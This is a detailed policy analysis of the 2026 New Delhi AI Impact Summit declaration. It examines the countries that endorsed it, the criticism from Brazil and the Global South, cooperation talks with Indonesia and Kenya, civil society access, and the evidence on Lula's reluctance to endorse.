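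Official descriptions of the declaration went further than its text. The Tribune's *Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Guatemala join New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reported an Indian government statement of 24 February that described a shared framework for "ethical, inclusive, secure and sustainable" AI. The declaration contains only one of those four adjectives, "secure". The European Commission's announcement, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), linked the endorsement to stronger global AI governance.

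The declaration's single reference to national sovereignty gives Brazil's case little support. The endorsers promise to work towards a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". This protects a government from interference by others, which suits the United States at least as well as Brazil, and it does not extend to digital sovereignty. That one clause is weak evidence of a focus on sovereignty, though Tech Policy Press reported that many people had welcomed the declaration for that focus.

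The text's closest reference to the UN is the phrase "existing international and other initiatives". The BRICS leaders had declared in 2025 that every country has a right to benefit from AI, develop it and use it, but the endorsers in New Delhi recognised only "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources". The boldest passage for a developing country is probably the one on science, which mentions "structural barriers" to research infrastructure but does not specify what they are or who should remove them.

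### Görgen's criticism

Görgen's article in CircleID is the fullest Brazilian attack on the declaration. He objects most to its omission of economic questions. It contains nothing on technology transfer (the sharing of designs and know-how so that a country can build systems itself), the concentration of the market in a few large companies, or payment for data that companies take from developing countries. Görgen argues that a promise to democratise AI is empty when every part of it is voluntary, because dependence comes from a lack of binding obligations rather than a lack of inclusive language. In his view, a declaration that ignores the present distribution of power helps to legitimise that distribution.

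He also warns of a financial risk that other critics mostly overlook. Investors have put billions of dollars into AI infrastructure, expecting profits that have not yet arrived. If governments in emerging economies subsidise data centres for fear of being left behind, they may be stuck with the debts when the boom ends. The declaration encourages wide adoption without mentioning this risk.

Görgen bases his institutional argument on ICANN. He says that when the United States government handed supervision of ICANN to a multistakeholder community, large American technology companies took the state's place. He also argues that ICANN sold new domains at prohibitive prices and that its accountability procedures were largely for show. In his view, governments had taken central responsibility for AI away from the UN by choosing multistakeholder language in New Delhi, and had begun to follow the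 same course as ICANN.

The comparison is less exact than he suggests. ICANN decides which top-level domains exist and who runs them. The AI declaration creates no body with comparable power, and it uses "multistakeholder" only of engagement and of a general approach to cooperation. The endorsers also took nothing away from the UN, whose own work on AI continued. Even the BRICS statement, which put the UN at the centre, accepted a complementary role for multistakeholder bodies.

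His argument is more convincing in a narrower form: if governments set no rules, the companies that own the leading systems will decide most questions themselves. The paragraph on security gives this some support, since it stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and mentions public policy only in general terms. Open Future makes a related criticism, citing Amnesty International's complaint that the summit produced no enforceable measures against biometric surveillance, predictive policing or opaque decisions by public authorities.

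Some analysts look to the UN for such measures. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) accepts that the declaration lacks ways to hold anyone to account, and assigns that task to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), by the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, recommends using the Global Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel to connect the results of the summits with other efforts. On this view, the declaration's weakness matters less, provided the UN process is stronger.

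### Breadth against strength

The strongest argument for the declaration is the range of governments that endorsed it. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, another Indian think tank, called it "a great sign" that the United States, China, the EU, India, the United Kingdom and Russia had all accepted the same text. CPPR attributes this broad support to the summit's opt-in design, which let countries choose the instruments that suited them instead of agreeing on a single binding document. A declaration that put the UN in charge or restricted large technology companies would almost certainly have lost the support of the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies.

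The comparison with Paris only partly supports this defence. China had already backed the Paris statement, so winning its support did not require a thinner text. The clear gains were the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in 2025. Russia, which had not joined the declarations of the first two summits, also supported the New Delhi text.

The American change of position fits the argument well. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance had wanted more attention to AI's opportunities and criticised European regulation. The New Delhi text is about opportunities and requires no regulation. The British change fits less well. In 2025 the British government complained that the Paris statement was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The New Delhi declaration has even less on governance, though its emphasis on security may have helped.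 Britain had by then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told reporters that the declaration's wide endorsement, "especially from the US", showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved", according to Dawn. That goes a little too far, because the EU, which has a binding AI law, endorsed the same text. A declaration that restricts nobody can attract governments with opposite policies. But the American endorsement did not cover the Trusted AI Commons, which promises practical tools to countries with few resources. On the available evidence, American support gave those countries little beyond one more endorsement of the declaration.

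In exchange for that name, developing countries gave up language that their diplomats could have quoted in later negotiations, such as a sentence on the central role of the UN. This loss is also easy to exaggerate, since neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi one was binding.

Brazil and India had reason to value that compromise differently. At the Paris summit, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a statement without the United States. For Brazil, a similar statement that named the UN might have been more useful than a longer list of endorsements. India, as host, could present the widest endorsement of any summit in the series as proof that a Global South country can lead a summit of this size.

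### Who endorsed it and who did not

The published totals of 88, 91 and 92 endorsers are successive counts. India announced 88 on 21 February. Bangladesh joined next and appears in the list of 89 in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 on 24 February.

Comparing the lists shows that the 92nd name is Colombia. It comes after Croatia on the foreign ministry's list, out of alphabetical order, which suggests that someone added it late. Singh and colleagues refer in one essay to 92 countries plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, but the total of 92 already includes those two organisations. The ministry's list still had 92 names at the end of May 2026.

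All 27 EU members endorsed the declaration, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. Uganda and Ghana did not, although their officials came to New Delhi looking for cooperation. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, and South Africa, which had chaired the G20 the year before, are also missing. The African Union Commission endorsed the Paris statement, by Singh and colleagues' count, but did not endorse the New Delhi Declaration, the first from a summit in the Global South. Argentina, Pakistan, Malaysia and Viet Nam are also absent.

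A missing name does not prove that a government objected. Nigeria endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, which suggests it was willing to take part in the summit's work. Other governments may have sent officials without the authority to endorse a leaders' text, or may have needed approval at home. The four late additions, none of them African, show that some governments took longer.

BRICS was more united. Of the 11 members that South Centre lists, all but South Africa endorsed the declaration. The previous July, the group had promised to promote its shared, UN-centred approach to AI in other international forums, but the declaration that Brazil and nine other members endorsed left that approach out.

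## Cooperation talks among developing countries, 16 to 21 February

News reports from the summit present Uganda and Ghana as part of a growing partnership among developing countries, though neither endorsed the AI declaration. Officials from Uganda, Ghana, Indonesia and Kenya asked for cooperation in New Delhi, and most wanted help from India, such as advice, data, investment or computing power. Kenya left with two agreements and Indonesia with a series of business contacts. There is no sign that developing countries bargained as a group with the AI companies or with richer governments.

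### The ANI interviews

The most widely repeated account is a story that the Indian news agency ANI released on 16 February, the first day of the summit. *Global South cooperation takes centre stage at India AI impact summit 2026* (Adhana, 2026) contains brief interviews with three officials. None was a minister, and none mentioned a new agreement.

Kautsarina Adam of Indonesia hoped for help with AI skills, public awareness and regulation, and said her country could use datasets from India. ANI places her at the "Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, Indonesia", but that is the name of Uganda's ministry. The agency probably confused her post with that of the Ugandan official in the same story. TelSoc's *Ms Kautsarina*, a profile from about 2017, describes a government researcher of that name who worked on telecommunications policy and information security at Indonesia's communications ministry.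 The two are probably the same person, but her position in 2026 is uncertain.

Irene Karungi Sekitoleko, a senior infrastructure engineer at the Ugandan ministry, made the most specific requests. Uganda was still developing its rules for AI, and she wanted to learn how India writes such rules, expands successful projects and designs them for local conditions. She also asked all the countries at the summit for partners to help with Uganda's shortage of compute.

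Maxwell Ababio, head of technology and ethics at Ghana's Data Protection Commission, described his country's efforts to finish a national AI strategy and its work with Rwanda through policy networks. The work with Rwanda began before the summit and is the only cooperation in the story that did not centre on India.

ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) retold the story in stronger terms than ANI. It described delegates joining in New Delhi "to forge strategic partnerships" and quoted Ababio as saying there was "a clear appetite for deeper collaboration", whereas the ANI reporter only described him as optimistic about it. The interviews are fair evidence of what three officials wanted in February, but not that anyone agreed to provide it.

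### Indonesia, from New Delhi to Jakarta

Indonesia's deputy minister for communication and digital affairs, Nezar Patria, held more substantial meetings between 18 and 20 February. According to the Indonesian news agency Antara (2026), he discussed chip assembly, AI infrastructure, technology transfer and training with executives from Tata Group, which is building a plant in India to assemble and test chips, and Netweb Technologies, which makes AI servers. In return, Indonesia could offer its large reserves of silica sand, a raw material for chips that it wants to process at home. Nezar also met Qualcomm, Intel, Salesforce and Meta. The talks were all exploratory, and Antara reported no deal.

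In public, Nezar called for AI to serve as a public good and said that people needed "meaningful access" as well as infrastructure. RRI's *Indonesia Joins Global South, Pushes AI as a Public Good* (2026) presents this as a call Indonesia made with other developing countries, but the priorities it lists differ by country. Togo emphasised training and stronger public institutions, while Egypt wanted rules that balance innovation with public protection and control over data. RRI also describes Indonesia as a "bridge country" between different global interests, much the same role India claims for itself.

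Indonesia had a more practical role in the preparations. In *India and Indonesia*, the Indian diplomat Chakravorty (2026) wrote that India and two other countries co-chaired each of the seven working groups, and that Indonesia and the Netherlands contributed significantly to the group on economic growth and social good. That group produced the Global AI Impact Commons, the public collection of AI projects.

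Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI Governance* reports that Brazil co-chaired the security group with Japan. The endorsers of the AI declaration recognised the Trusted AI Commons, so the organisation's complaint that the declaration ignored the group's results is not quite right. In both groups a developing country worked with a rich one, so neither was a forum where the Global South could settle its own position.

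Modi made a state visit to Indonesia from 6 to 8 July 2026. The joint statement, published by PMIndia (2026), has 58 paragraphs and mentions AI once, in a list of subjects for further talks on cyber cooperation. It does not mention semiconductors, Tata or Netweb. The digital results were more modest and more concrete:

- the launch of the Indonesia Open Network, which helps small businesses sell online and uses the architecture of an Indian commerce network
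- a memorandum on telecommunications
- progress towards linking the two countries' QR payment systems

India was therefore supplying Indonesia with designs for digital public infrastructure rather than with AI. The leaders also agreed to cooperate on "strengthening the voice of the Global South", and Indonesia supported India's BRICS chairmanship. However, the leaders did not set out a shared position on AI rules.

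On 1 August, Nezar said that the two countries complemented each other and that the visit had produced 16 new agreements. These covered many fields, including medicine regulation and elections. RRI's *Indonesia and India Position Digital Partnership as Strategic Complementarity* (2026) also reports his complaint that countries like Indonesia are treated in global competition as markets rather than builders of AI. He asked Indian companies to open research centres in Indonesia, "not just sales offices". Indonesia evidently did not want to replace dependence on American suppliers with dependence on Indian ones.

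### Kenya's agreements

Kenya secured the most concrete results. On 19 February it signed a framework agreement with India to pilot DigiLocker, an Indian system in which people store official documents that offices can verify immediately. DigiLocker has more than 500 million users in India, according to News On AIR's *India and Kenya sign Implementation Framework Agreement for DigiLocker pilot project* (2026).

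An Indian government agency will develop the Kenyan version of DigiLocker with Kenya's information ministry and adapt it to local requirements. The project is part of the Indian foreign ministry's development cooperation programme, according to Asianet Newsable's *India-Kenya digital cooperation*, so it is closer to aid than to a sale. But DigiLocker is not an AI system, and the agreement covers only a pilot.

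The second agreement, which does concern AI, is a letter of strategic intent linking Kenya, India and Italy. The Embassy of Italy in New Delhi calls it the first example of "triangular cooperation" on inclusive AI that respects control over data. In triangular cooperation, a richer country supports work between developing ones. The partners want to take AI projects from pilots to full use, particularly voice systems in African languages, which many people could use without having to read or write in English.

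The letter is not binding, and the Indian government did not sign it. *India, Italy and Kenya partner drive sovereign AI adoption across Africa* (2026), from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, lists the signatories as a senior Kenyan official, the head of an Italian government AI programme and the chief executive of India's EkStep Foundation. The ministry says the aim is "Africa-led" infrastructure, but the letter does not commit anyone to pay for it.

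Reports of a Kenyan offer on minerals need more caution, because The Tribune's *Kenya seeks deeper collaboration with India in AI, critical minerals* (2026) attributes the remarks to an executive of the company Qhala, not a minister. She invited India to take Kenya's lithium "and then build your chips", according to Asianet Newsable's *Kenya seeks AI, semiconductor collaboration with India at AI Summit* (2026), though lithium is used mainly in batteries. Her proposal would also leave Kenya exporting a raw mineral, which Nezar wanted Indonesia to avoid.

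Kenya had committed more to the summit than most countries. Almost 150 Kenyans, led by a cabinet minister, were expected to attend, along with representatives of more than 40 African countries, according to *Global South voices can shape artificial intelligence agenda*, an opinion piece The Standard published beforehand. Far fewer African countries endorsed the AI declaration, which provided no money or projects for those that did, such as Rwanda and Ethiopia.

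### Compute and the ITU pilot

Uganda's request for compute was the hardest to meet, because a country that shares its chips has fewer for its own researchers and companies. India was planning mainly for its own needs. According to Singh and colleagues, an Indian government white paper of December 2025 proposed treating compute, datasets and AI models as digital public goods but dealt primarily with access inside India.

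India also announced a target of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, by the end of 2026. On 9 October its communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, said the national AI programme had more than 38,000 GPUs and was adding 20,000, according to Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). On these figures, India was well short of its target and had little computing capacity to spare.

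Scindia was opening a workshop that his government held with the UN's ITU. India is one of ten pilot countries in an ITU programme, alongside others from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Gulf. Participants worked on a plan for bringing AI into priority sectors and sharing what they learn. They also discussed the requirements for an AI "sandbox", a controlled setting in which officials can test a system for fairness, reliability and safety before the public uses it.

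India contributes its model of shared compute, open datasets and digital public infrastructure. A country like Uganda could learn how to buy chips centrally and allocate time on them, but it would still have to find chips to buy. The programme is still a more organised way to learn than the February conversations. If ten countries test systems in similar ways, they can compare results, and a UN agency can continue the work after a summit ends.

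### Learning, buying and bargaining

These contacts amount to cooperation, but a country can learn or buy from India without joining a coalition. Coalition members would have to act together towards others, for example by demanding the same terms from a cloud company, buying compute jointly, or refusing to endorse a text unless it included a clause they all wanted.

Officials in New Delhi mostly wanted to learn. Adam, Sekitoleko and Ababio all wanted to draw on India's experience, and the Global AI Impact Commons is also meant for learning. Nezar discussed investment and trade with Tata and Netweb, with India as a possible supplier. Joint bargaining does not appear in any account of the week.

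Developing countries issued no joint text of their own. The United States and most of Europe also joined the AI declaration. The voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI gives its supporters no common position towards the companies that own most AI resources. BRICS leaders had agreed on a common text in 2025, but their governments did not turn it into a joint demand in New Delhi.

There was no shared fund either. The closest proposal came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI during his visit. According to South Centre, the fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power so that each developing country had at least a minimum capacity. It would depend on voluntary contributions, and in May 2026 it was still a proposal. For comparison, companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment in India around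 the time of the summit.

That investment helps explain why India did not organise a bargaining group, since a government courting Google and Microsoft has little reason to unite their customers against them. Sinha (2026) argues in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that the government designed the summit to attract private money, and so missed a chance to lead "middle powers" in pooling resources and using their combined markets as leverage. Sinha adds that India has often made strong statements about digital sovereignty and then retreated under lobbying and foreign pressure, especially from the United States. The article appeared on 18 February, before the summit ended, but nothing in the following days contradicted it.

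South Centre is more positive, arguing that the summit made developing countries' concerns central to the global discussion and identified priorities that they can now refine at the UN. There is some evidence of a shared outlook to build on. In *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), a participant from the software organisation Mozilla reported that, in discussions among themselves, people from the Global South rejected partnerships based on dependency, and that many countries wanted control of their data and a choice of suppliers. But the participant found that the concentration of the AI market remained "an elephant in the room".

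The countries' immediate needs also differed. Uganda lacked compute, Indonesia wanted factories and research centres, and Egypt was concerned with rules. A coalition was still possible, since all three would gain from contracts that let them change suppliers. But someone would have to find their common demands, and India, the host, had other priorities.

### The Global South Alliance

The Global South Alliance, a group of civil society organisations founded in 2022, best fit the word "coalition" among the groups in New Delhi. It expected about 15 of its 26 members to attend. The alliance wanted the summit to take up workers' rights, real participation in decisions, and protection for communities' data, knowledge and territory, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Global South Alliance at the AI Impact Summit*.

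Unlike the governments, the Alliance had a joint text, a letter sent before the summit that asked for stronger and more formal participation by civil society. The organisers did not adopt the Alliance's recommendations, according to Data Privacy Brasil. Three organisations from the same network, including Data Privacy Brasil, run a small grant fund for research and advocacy in the Global South, whose second round drew more than 80 proposals. The Alliance had common positions and some shared money, but no votes or markets to bargain with.

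Its provisional programme shows that its members were on the periphery of the event. Only one of the nine sessions they were due to take part in was at Bharat Mandapam, the main venue. The session on "AI Governance from the South" took place at the India International Centre, elsewhere in the city.

The Alliance has since agreed on shared priorities for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. For the Swiss summit in 2027, it recommends drawing on the experience of internet governance, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *From Participation to Agenda-Setting*. Görgen draws the opposite lesson from the history of ICANN. Formal procedures would let the Alliance help draft texts, but his warning about company control still applies if companies use the same procedures with far more money and staff.

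### Seats for companies and for civil society

The complaint about access began before the summit opened. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, Gupta (2026) analysed the programme's 793 public events. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. Company heads had their own roundtable, but trade union leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no equivalent high-level meeting.

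This was an analysis of the programme, but events on the main day support it. According to Tech Policy Press, the organisers did not admit civil society when Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives on 19 February. Security might explain why the guest list was short, but not why it included company executives.

Sacha Alanoca and Chinasa Okolo, writing for Brookings, make a similar criticism of corporate influence. They cite Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who objected that civil society was outside the main discussions while technology executives took part. Nelson said this on the summit's only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room in the last slot on the last day. She also pointed out that the dates clashed with the start of Ramadan.

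Alanoca and Okolo argue that the exclusion affected the substance of the debate, because claims by company leaders went unchallenged. They cite Sam Altman's defence of AI's energy use, in which he said that it also takes a lot of energy to "train a human".

Amnesty International went further in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026), calling strong engagement with civil society and affected communities "woefully absent from the start". That is too sweeping if it means nobody was consulted. The Indian group IT for Change (2026) took part in three consultations held by working group chairs, on human capital, on resilience and efficiency, and on democratising AI resources. The government also accredited civil society sessions in the main programme, and Alanoca and Okolo acknowledge that this was the first summit in the series open to people without an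 invitation.

Civil society therefore had plenty of places to speak but little influence over decisions. The Tech Policy Press article, whose authors helped organise a side event for more than 400 experts, says the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". Because India had granted the access, it could also withdraw it, and it did so on 19 February, the day that mattered most.

The organisers do not appear to have answered this complaint directly. In an interview, Elets eGov's *AI for all is not a slogan it is a design principle* (2026), a director of IndiaAI gave the organisation's general position that the summit brought together governments, industry, researchers and civil society. Vaishnaw apologised on 17 February to people who had problems on the opening day, but Business Today's *'If anybody has faced any problems...'* (2026) shows that he was responding to complaints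 about queues and overcrowding.

Alanoca and Okolo want civil society to help design the agenda for the 2027 summit in Geneva, and organisers to support participants who would struggle with visas and costs. Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities, so groups from poorer countries may find that summit even harder to attend than the one in New Delhi.

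## Lula's speech and Brazil's reluctant endorsement, 19 to 21 February

Lula had access in New Delhi that civil society groups lacked. He sat beside Modi at the opening ceremony on 19 February, according to IANS's *Digital world returns to its homeland* (2026), and then addressed the other leaders. The newspaper Correio Braziliense (2026) had called the summit the highlight of his seven-day trip to Asia, where Brazil had built closer ties in response to American tariffs. In his speech, Lula argued that the United Nations should lead AI governance. Two days later, India announced the AI declaration, which does not mention the UN. Brazil was among its first 88 endorsers.

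### From benefits and harms to domination

Lula opened by crediting Indian mathematicians with inventing the binary system, the basis of modern computing, more than 2,000 years ago. He then warned that "the Fourth Industrial Revolution is advancing rapidly while multilateralism is dangerously retreating." He compared AI with aviation, atomic energy, genetic engineering and the space race, which could all improve life for everyone or "cast shadows upon it".

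Lula listed AI's benefits as higher industrial productivity, better public services and medicine, and more secure food and energy supplies. According to ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*, the harms he listed were hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and femicide (the killing of women because they are women). Video Highlight's *Lula participa de sessão plenária de cúpula sobre impacto da Inteligência Artificial*, an automatic summary of the government's video, adds autonomous weapons. Planalto's *Mission to India* (2026), the Brazilian presidency's official page for the visit, gave prominence to his warning that AI-manipulated disinformation distorts elections. Brazil was due to hold a general election in October.

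He then said that algorithms are "part of a complex power structure" in which computing capacity, infrastructure and capital are crucial. Dias quotes his complaint that a handful of conglomerates appropriate the data of citizens, companies and public bodies without an "equivalent return in value generation and income". According to Video Highlight's summary, he also said that about 2.6 billion people have no digital connection and that 660 million will still lack electricity in 2030. He said that if only a few control the algorithms and the infrastructure, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination".

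Companies could address the complaint about data by paying for what they take or by moving more research and skilled jobs to Brazil. Payment would not end domination, however. Ending it would require either alternative suppliers or rules that bind the owners.

According to Video Highlight, Lula also argued for regulating large technology companies, linking this to human rights online, reliable information and the protection of creative industries. He said that business models that profit from personal data feed political radicalisation. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Summit* describes this as a call for regulation based on rights, with clearer duties for companies whose systems seriously threaten those rights. Brazil could write such duties into its own law, and Lula mentioned the AI bill then before Congress, but he looked to international governance to address the distribution of computing power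 and capital between countries.

### Why the United Nations

Before he came to the UN, Lula mentioned China's proposed organisation for AI cooperation, which would focus on developing countries, and the Global Partnership on AI, which began within the G7 group of rich democracies under its Canadian and French presidencies. He did not attack either of them, but said that "none of these forums can replace the universality of the United Nations".

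His objection was therefore about membership. China would have a founder's influence over its organisation, and the Global Partnership grew out of a club to which no developing country belongs, whereas almost every state is a member of the UN. The BRICS leaders had raised a related concern in 2025, warning that "the proliferation of governance initiatives" could worsen existing inequalities between countries, a passage Data Privacy Brasil quoted before the summit in *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit*. A small foreign ministry may struggle to follow even two or three forums, while a large government can send experts to all of them and favour the one that suits it.

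South Centre also blames the growing number of high-level AI events for marginalising many developing countries' priorities. Its remedy is to link the summits to the UN's work, but that does not depend on every summit text naming the UN.

At a press conference on 22 February, Lula said the UN "can produce excellent diagnoses, but it lacks the remedy" and has "very limited effectiveness" as it stands (Planalto, *President Lula's press statement and press conference in New Delhi*). He was speaking about wars and the Security Council rather than AI, and he wanted to reform the UN, not abandon it. The reform he had in mind was a larger Security Council, which he had said the day before that Brazil, India, Germany and Japan had been requesting for more than twenty years (Planalto, *President Lula's Press Statement during the State Visit to India*, 2026).

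Other UN bodies can discuss and adopt AI rules, so countries would not have to wait for a new Security Council. Lula's argument is more persuasive on who should have a say in the rules than on how the UN would enforce them against American opposition.

### Modi on the same questions

Some of Modi's language was close to Lula's. In his opening address, he said that AI must not reduce people to "mere data points or raw material", according to PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He compared AI with satellite navigation, which suggests a route but lets the driver choose the direction. He said people should give AI "the open sky" but keep command in their own hands.

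A Brazilian negotiator could have accepted all five parts of Modi's position, which he summed up in the acronym MANAV, from a word meaning "human". The parts are moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national data sovereignty, accessibility, and lawful, verifiable AI, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

The leaders differed more over remedies. Both worried about fabricated content, but Modi focused on identifying it. In posts collected in PMINDIA's *PM shares the glimpses of inauguration of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said that deepfakes were destabilising open societies and called for watermarks and clear labelling of sources. Watermarks show where a video came from, but they do not change the incentives of platforms that earn money when it spreads, which Lula wanted regulation to address.

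Lula and Modi also meant different things when they talked about data. Lula was concerned with who profits from it. Modi also wanted AI training to respect data sovereignty, but in Data Privacy Brasil's account he emphasized quality, using the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" to argue that a system trained on insecure or unbalanced data cannot give trustworthy results. At the leaders' plenary, according to PMINDIA's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he proposed a trusted global framework for data, "glass box" safety rules that people can see and check, and AI with human values built into it. None of these proposals gives the UN a task or limits the size of a company.

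Data Privacy Brasil explains the contrast through economic policy, arguing that Modi used the summit to promote a new kind of industrial policy for AI. Older development policies relied on state banks, state-owned companies and selective public investment. The newer approach offers incentives to large technology companies, sets ambitious targets for training workers, and treats the companies' systems as "essential infrastructure" that Indian businesses can build on.

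Indian companies also announced large investments alongside the American ones. Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm Jio announced $109.8 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, and the Adani Group promised $100 billion by 2035 for data centres that run on renewable energy. If they carry out these plans, private investment will also give India more domestically owned infrastructure. Modi therefore had less reason than Lula, whose government was courting foreign investors, to see a conflict between attracting business and protecting sovereignty.

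The organisation warns against treating the two approaches as opposites, because predictable laws can give investors stability. This is a fair point about domestic policy, and Brazil was trying to combine regulation with incentives for data centres. It is less helpful for an international text, because governments can pursue Modi's aims through voluntary cooperation, and the AI declaration offers plenty of that, but Lula was asking for rules that some governments and companies did not want.

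Indian coverage of Lula's speech was uneven. The state broadcaster's short item, News On AIR's *Brazil Advocates Human-Centric AI to Strengthen Social Cohesion and Democracy* (2026), reported that he wanted people at the centre of decisions and AI that strengthens democracy and national sovereignty. It mentioned neither the UN nor the technology companies, which made him sound much like Modi. The news agency ANI's story, published by Lokmat Times as *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI Governance at India Summit* (2026), began with his call for multilateral governance.

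### The meeting with Google

Lula also met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the day of the speech. Dias places the meeting after the speech, but IANS says only that it took place "earlier in the day", so the order is uncertain.

Lula wrote on X, as quoted by IANS, that Pichai talked about Brazil's importance to Google, the company's investments and public-sector partnerships there, and a new engineering centre in São Paulo. Lula said he presented Brazil's AI plan, its digital public services and its plan to attract investment in data centres. He also raised the risks of AI, especially for girls and women, and discussed the AI bill, which includes measures to protect Brazil's creative industry. He wrote that Google had signalled that it wanted to deepen its partnership with the government.

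Pichai posted that he and Lula had discussed how AI could contribute to Brazil's development agenda, according to Blockchain.News' *Sundar Pichai Meets President Lula at AI Impact Summit* (2026). Pichai also met Modi during the summit. Modi's post about their conversation, in PMINDIA's *Google CEO meets PM*, covered India's work on AI and how Google could work with Indian students and professionals.

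Dias saw the meeting as a symbol of the gap between Lula's words and his government's policy. He had attacked the concentration of power in a few companies, yet he discussed investment with the head of one of them and posed for the presidency's photographer. Google was already a large supplier to Brazil's public sector. Dias does not mention that Lula brought up regulation, so her account makes the meeting look friendlier to Google than his does.

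Even so, Lula's posts do not mention the main complaints of his speech. They refer to creative work and the safety of women and girls, but not to payment for data, Google's market power or the terms on which ministries buy its services. Lula may have raised these matters in private. The meeting is better evidence of what Brazil wanted from Google, including data centres, than of a retreat on regulation. A government can tax, regulate and buy from the same company, although it has less bargaining power if it has few other suppliers.

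### The evidence that Lula was reluctant

The claim that Lula hesitated over the AI declaration comes from Görgen's article in CircleID, published in the week after the summit. He wrote that "it is known" that Lula was reluctant to sign, because the text referred to neither multilateralism nor the United Nations, and that Brazil endorsed it "at the last minute". He gave no source for this.

Dias repeated the claim on 27 February and attributed it to "a report by CircleID". That wording gives the claim too much weight, because CircleID is a site where internet professionals publish their own posts and Görgen's article is an opinion piece. Dias cites no other source for Lula's reluctance, so the two articles count as one source.

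Görgen may have been in a position to know. His byline lists him as a "Specialist in Public Policy and Government Management", the English version of a job title in Brazil's federal civil service. Someone with that job could easily have colleagues in the Brazilian delegation, which Data Privacy Brasil expected before the summit to include officials from the foreign, management and science ministries. But the byline does not name a ministry, and the title alone does not connect him with the negotiations.

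The timing he describes is plausible, because India was still collecting endorsements on 20 February and Brazil could have been among the last to join before the announcement. But a late endorsement would not prove reluctance, since several other governments must have joined in the same period for ordinary reasons, such as waiting for approval from home.

Lula's public statements neither confirm nor contradict the claim. On 21 February, standing beside Modi, he said the invitation to the summit reflected "the harmony and mutual trust that unite us" and called both countries defenders of multilateralism. He did not comment on the AI declaration. The next day he took questions from Bloomberg, Exame, AFP, Metrópoles, Sputnik, TV Globo and UOL. The journalists asked about tariffs, minerals, BRICS, crime and Carnival, but not about the declaration, and Lula did not bring it up. He mentioned AI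 only as a field for investment and partnership with India.

On 20 February, Brazil's ambassador, Kenneth da Nobrega, also praised India's work in organising the summit and said that Lula and Modi were becoming "more and more friends", according to LatestLY's *PM Modi, Prez Lula not only colleagues but have become friends* (2026).

This silence is weak evidence against Görgen, because a president on a state visit has good reason not to criticise his host's main achievement of the week. Lula practically said so when a reporter asked about his private conversation with Modi: "I came here to discuss convergence between Brazil and India." Some reluctance is likely, since he had just told the same leaders in his speech of 19 February that nothing could replace the UN. But although his disagreement with the text's approach is well documented, Görgen's unsourced sentence is the only direct evidence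 that Lula hesitated to endorse it.

### What Brazil could gain or lose by refusing

Refusing to endorse the AI declaration would have made Brazil's position clear. Anyone who later proposed the New Delhi text as a model for UN negotiations would have had to explain why one of the largest developing democracies had rejected it. Brazil could also have pointed out that the BRICS leaders, including Modi, had accepted stronger language seven months earlier.

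The United States and the United Kingdom had refused to endorse the Paris statement and then got a text in New Delhi that both could endorse. Brazil could not expect the same result from refusing, because a future host would have less reason to rewrite a text to win Brazil back. A refusal was also unlikely to change the New Delhi wording, which had stood since 10 February.

Refusing to endorse the text would mainly have hurt Brazil's relations with India. The main day of Lula's state visit was 21 February, when the two governments concluded their agreements on minerals, health and digital technology. Several ministers and 300 business leaders had already arrived. India would probably not have abandoned agreements that served its own interests over a non-binding text, but a public refusal on the same day would have embarrassed Modi and could have damaged goodwill toward Brazil.

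Brazil also needed India's goodwill for its multilateral aims. Both countries want permanent seats on the Security Council and support each other's campaigns. India also held the BRICS chair for 2026, and Lula told reporters that the country in the chair sets the agenda: "We do not negotiate the agenda." If Brazil wanted BRICS to keep promoting the group's 2025 statement on AI, it had to work with India, and withholding its endorsement would have meant rejecting India's summit declaration.

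Brazil had also contributed to the summit by co-chairing the security group and supporting the Trusted AI Commons. Refusing to endorse the main text would not have undone that work, but Brazilian diplomats would have had to explain why they supported the Commons and rejected the main text. South Africa would have been the only other BRICS country not to endorse it.

Görgen argues that Brazil is isolated in another way, because it endorsed a declaration that celebrates principles but stayed outside Pax Silica, where countries write the rules. He accepts that staying out of the American-led pact may not hurt Brazil in the short term, since members take on obligations in export and security policy. The drawback is less help from American diplomats in buying advanced chips. Refusing the declaration would not have changed that, because the two agreements had separate memberships and purposes.

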